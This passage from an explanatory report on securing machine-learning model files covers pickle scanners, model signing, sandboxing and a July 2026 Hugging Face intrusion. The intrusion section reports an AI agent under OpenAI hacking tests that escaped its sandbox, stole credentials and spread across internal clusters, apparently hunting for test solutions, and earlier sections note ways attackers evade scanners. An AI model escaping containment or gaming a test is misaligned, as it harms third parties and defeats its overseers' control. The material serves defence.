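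The test covered only eleven files, and the scanners may have improved since. But the labels affect how people behave. In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with scanners.

### Detectors that learn from examples

A learned detector is trained to recognise malicious files, so nobody has to list the dangerous functions. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) describes one that uses only the proportions of opcodes in a pickle program. In the five-opcode program that prints "Hello World!", for example, each opcode makes up 20% of the total.

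The researchers collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. They labelled them by translating each pickle program into ordinary Python and inspecting the result, then trained several classifiers. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. In the test, it caught 87.5% of the malicious files and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones.

Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 score of 90.01% for the random forest and 62.75% for the best existing scanner. The F1 score combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of warnings that are correct. However, the two scores seem to be calculated differently. The detection rates fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, for which the F1 score would be 82.4%. Averaging this with the equivalent score for harmless files gives the reported 90.01%, whereas the scores for PickleScan and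 ClamAV count only malicious files. SafePickle still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. With only 16 malicious files, a single error also changes the detection rate by about six percentage points.

SafePickle did worse on the files from the PickleBall study, which it had not seen in training. It wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless files, compared with 7% for PickleScan, and caught slightly fewer of the malicious ones. The reported F1 score for this test is 81.22%, but with 82 malicious and 255 harmless files, the published detection rates would give only about 59%. This test contradicts Ohayon and colleagues' conclusion that SafePickle consistently outperforms existing scanners.

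SafePickle's advantage is in detecting disguised files. It caught all nine files that the researchers rebuilt from an earlier study of scanner evasion, most of them compressed or packed inside archives. But opcode proportions contain no function names, so a file that prints a message can have the same proportions as one that runs a system command. An attacker could also add harmless opcodes to change the proportions. Ohayon and colleagues leave testing such attacks to future work.

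Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, instead examines how a file uses each function. It simulates the pickle machine without calling anything dangerous, finds the steps that import, call or change something, and checks whether they fit the process of rebuilding a model. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but at that rate, scanning 10,000 harmless models would still produce 70 false alarms.

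### Detectors that watch the model run

ModelShield, the monitor that Ali and Case built, reports a model only if it does something harmful. It records the model's requests to the operating system and compares them with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour, such as reading a login key and then sending a similar amount of data to another computer. Checking a model took a median of 12.3 seconds.

The table compares ModelShield with other tools on the PickleBall files. The SafePickle figures are from Ohayon and colleagues, who used a slightly different selection of files, and the rest are from Ali and Case.

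| Tool | What it examines | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Names and features on a list | 89% | 6% |
| PickleScan | Imported names | 94% | 6% |
| ModelAudit | Names and features on a list | 98% | 36% |
| SafePickle | Opcode proportions | 93% | 39% |
| ModelShield | Behaviour | 56% | 0% |

ModelShield's low detection rate is less serious than it looks, because 23 of the 37 malicious files it missed ran without doing any harm, and 16 of those only printed a message. But nine others failed to run properly because they needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked, and they could still do harm on a machine that has what they need. A monitor also has to run the malicious model, so the monitor itself needs to be isolated.

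### How model signing works

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single weight changes the hash. A user who knows the correct hash can confirm that a download is intact. But if the hash is on the same web page as the model, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both.

A digital signature prevents this. The publisher creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one with the public key.

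Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a standard for signing models in any format. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, developed it with companies including Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the configuration and the tokenizer.
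2. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with the private key.
3. The publisher distributes the signature as a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
4. The user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher.

Signing all the files together is important because many attacks change only one small file. If someone replaced a model's chat template, the signature check would fail even though the weights were intact. The user's software should also reject any file not listed in the manifest, since a file such as `None.py` can be dangerous just by being in the folder.

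Publishers can sign models with their own keys, certificates from their company, or Sigstore, a free signing service that links a signature to an existing online account. With Sigstore, the publisher has no long-term private key to protect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the user specifies which account should have signed the model and which identity provider authenticates that account. HiddenLayer reports that two model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, are adopting the standard.

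A provenance record is a signed statement of how a model was made. Maruseac and colleagues planned to extend the standard to cover details such as the sources of the training data and the hardware used. They are working on this with the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets tamper-proof records as a goal. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, such records would help users find the affected models.

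### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A signature proves who signed a model and that the model hasn't been changed since, but it doesn't prove that the model is harmless. The attacker who hid a Windows program in two GGUF files could have signed both, and every signature check would have passed. An honest publisher can also sign a model without knowing that its training data contained a backdoor. A signed provenance record has the same weakness, because the signer can put false information in it before signing.

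The user also has to know whose signature to expect. The fake OpenAI release by the account Open-OSS could have carried a valid signature from Open-OSS. An attacker who steals a private key, or takes over the account linked to a Sigstore signature, can sign models as the real publisher.

Quantizing a model changes its weights, so the original signature no longer matches. Whoever does the conversion has to sign the new version, and the user then has to trust that person as well as the original developer.

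Signing is still worthwhile because it would expose the replacement of weights in a popular repository, which no format in the previous sections can detect. It also lets a company accept models only from a short list of publishers.

### How isolation works

A container is a group of programs that can access only its own files, processes and network connections. It can't read the user's documents unless the user shares the folder that holds them. Containers start quickly and barely slow a program down, but they share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let an attacker out of the container.

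A virtual machine is a stronger sandbox because it has its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that separates the virtual machine from the host machine. Other sandboxes place a filter between the program and the kernel, so the program can't make most requests directly.

Graphics processors (GPUs) make strong isolation harder. A container that uses a GPU needs access to the GPU's driver, which is large, highly privileged software that gives attackers another target. A virtual machine usually reserves a whole GPU or a fixed share of one, so other programs can't use that capacity even when the model is idle. A filter has to interpret the driver's own commands, which may limit the driver versions it supports.

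Using a new sandbox for every request would separate users best, but each sandbox would have to load the weights again, which take up 3.4 GB for the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Keeping the model loaded between requests is much faster, but malicious code in it could then store one user's prompt and reveal it to the next user.

Two other precautions don't slow the GPU. The user can remove credentials, such as login keys and access tokens, so that an attacker can't steal them, and block outgoing connections, so that stolen data can't leave. With connections blocked, the user has to download every file in advance, because a library that tries to fetch something while loading will fail. Any exception weakens the block, even one for Hugging Face, because the malicious repositories that JFrog described uploaded stolen passwords there.

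A sandbox can also limit the resources a model uses. ModelShield, for example, limits each model's processor time, memory, open files and number of additional processes. GPU memory often needs a separate limit.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that people upload. In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the workers that do this. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the malicious dataset used both a dataset loader that accepted remote code and a template in a dataset's configuration. The attacker then took control of the machine that hosted the worker, collected credentials, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

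The attacker was an AI agent. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published eleven days later, reported that OpenAI had been testing the agent's hacking skills and that the agent was apparently looking for the test's solutions. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary, which gives more detail on how the agent got in. An HDF5 file that referred to other files on the worker's disk revealed the worker's secrets and access tokens. A Jinja template then ran arbitrary code. The same two features caused flaws in Keras and llama-cpp-python, and in both cases the attack came from a file that was supposed to contain only data.

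Running the worker in a pod, a group of containers, did not contain the attack. The secrets were inside the pod, where the agent could read them before it had run any code there. The agent could also move from the pod to its host machine and from there to other systems. Tailscale, a maker of private-network software, says the agent used a stolen Tailscale key. The company suggests that its alternative to stored keys, which relies on a program's verified identity, could have reduced the risk.

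The damage was still limited. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had changed any public models, datasets or apps, and confirmed that its published software was clean. According to the later report, the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test. Isolation may not be what limited the damage, since Hugging Face does not name a barrier that stopped the agent, and an agent looking for test solutions had little reason to alter public models.

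The agent had already escaped from OpenAI's sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in the proxy it used to download software packages. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames the sandbox's design, because every agent could reach a shared component that had network access. He points out that designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that an attacker will eventually get out, so they add further barriers to limit the damage.

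### Whether sandboxes make restricted formats unnecessary

A perfect sandbox would prevent a model's code from harming the machine. Suppliers could then ship any code, users could try new architectures immediately, and nobody would have to maintain an allowlist. TensorFlow's developers advise users to run untrusted models in a sandbox. Restricted formats can't replace sandboxes, because their loaders, such as llama.cpp's, have had memory-safety bugs.

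However, a sandbox doesn't protect the information that users give the model. The ONNX attack that leaks data between users in a batch works inside a sandbox, and Python code supplied with a model could do the same more easily. When a model uses a built-in architecture and safetensors weights, its files can't add such code.

Sandboxes also fail, and many people never set one up. Someone who tries a model on a laptop is likely to load it on the same machine as their documents and passwords, and a restricted format protects them without extra work. If they also use a sandbox, an attacker needs both a flaw in the loader and a way to escape the sandbox. Hugging Face's response combined the two approaches by closing the paths that let datasets run code and tightening the controls on its clusters.

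The case for using both a restricted format and a sandbox is stronger than for either alone. Restricting the format causes most users little trouble, because few repositories contain code, and Ohayon and colleagues also recommend combining sandboxes and monitoring with safer formats. A hobbyist who loads safetensors weights into a built-in architecture can reasonably skip the sandbox, but a company that runs strangers' models near valuable data should use one. Anyone who needs a supplier's code should run it without credentials or outgoing connections.

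### Which properties each measure adds

| Property | Scanning | Signing | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code execution on loading | Partly. It catches many known attacks. | No. A publisher can sign a file that runs code. | No, but it limits what the code can reach. |
| No outside effects when run | Partly. Some scanners recognise suspicious operators or behaviour. | No, for the same reason. | Yes, as long as the sandbox holds and blocks outgoing connections. |
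| Memory safety | Partly. A scanner can recognise files that exploit known bugs. | No. A signed file can still trigger a bug. | No, but it confines the damage. |
| Bounded cost | Partly. A scanner can reject files that declare enormous sizes. | No. A signed model can be any size. | Yes, if the sandbox limits time, disk space and memory, including GPU memory. |
| Known origin | No. | Yes, if the user checks for the right publisher and nobody has stolen the key or account. | No. |
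| Expected behaviour | Partly. Some detectors find known kinds of backdoor. | No. A signed model can contain a backdoor. | No. The model can still give sabotaged answers. |
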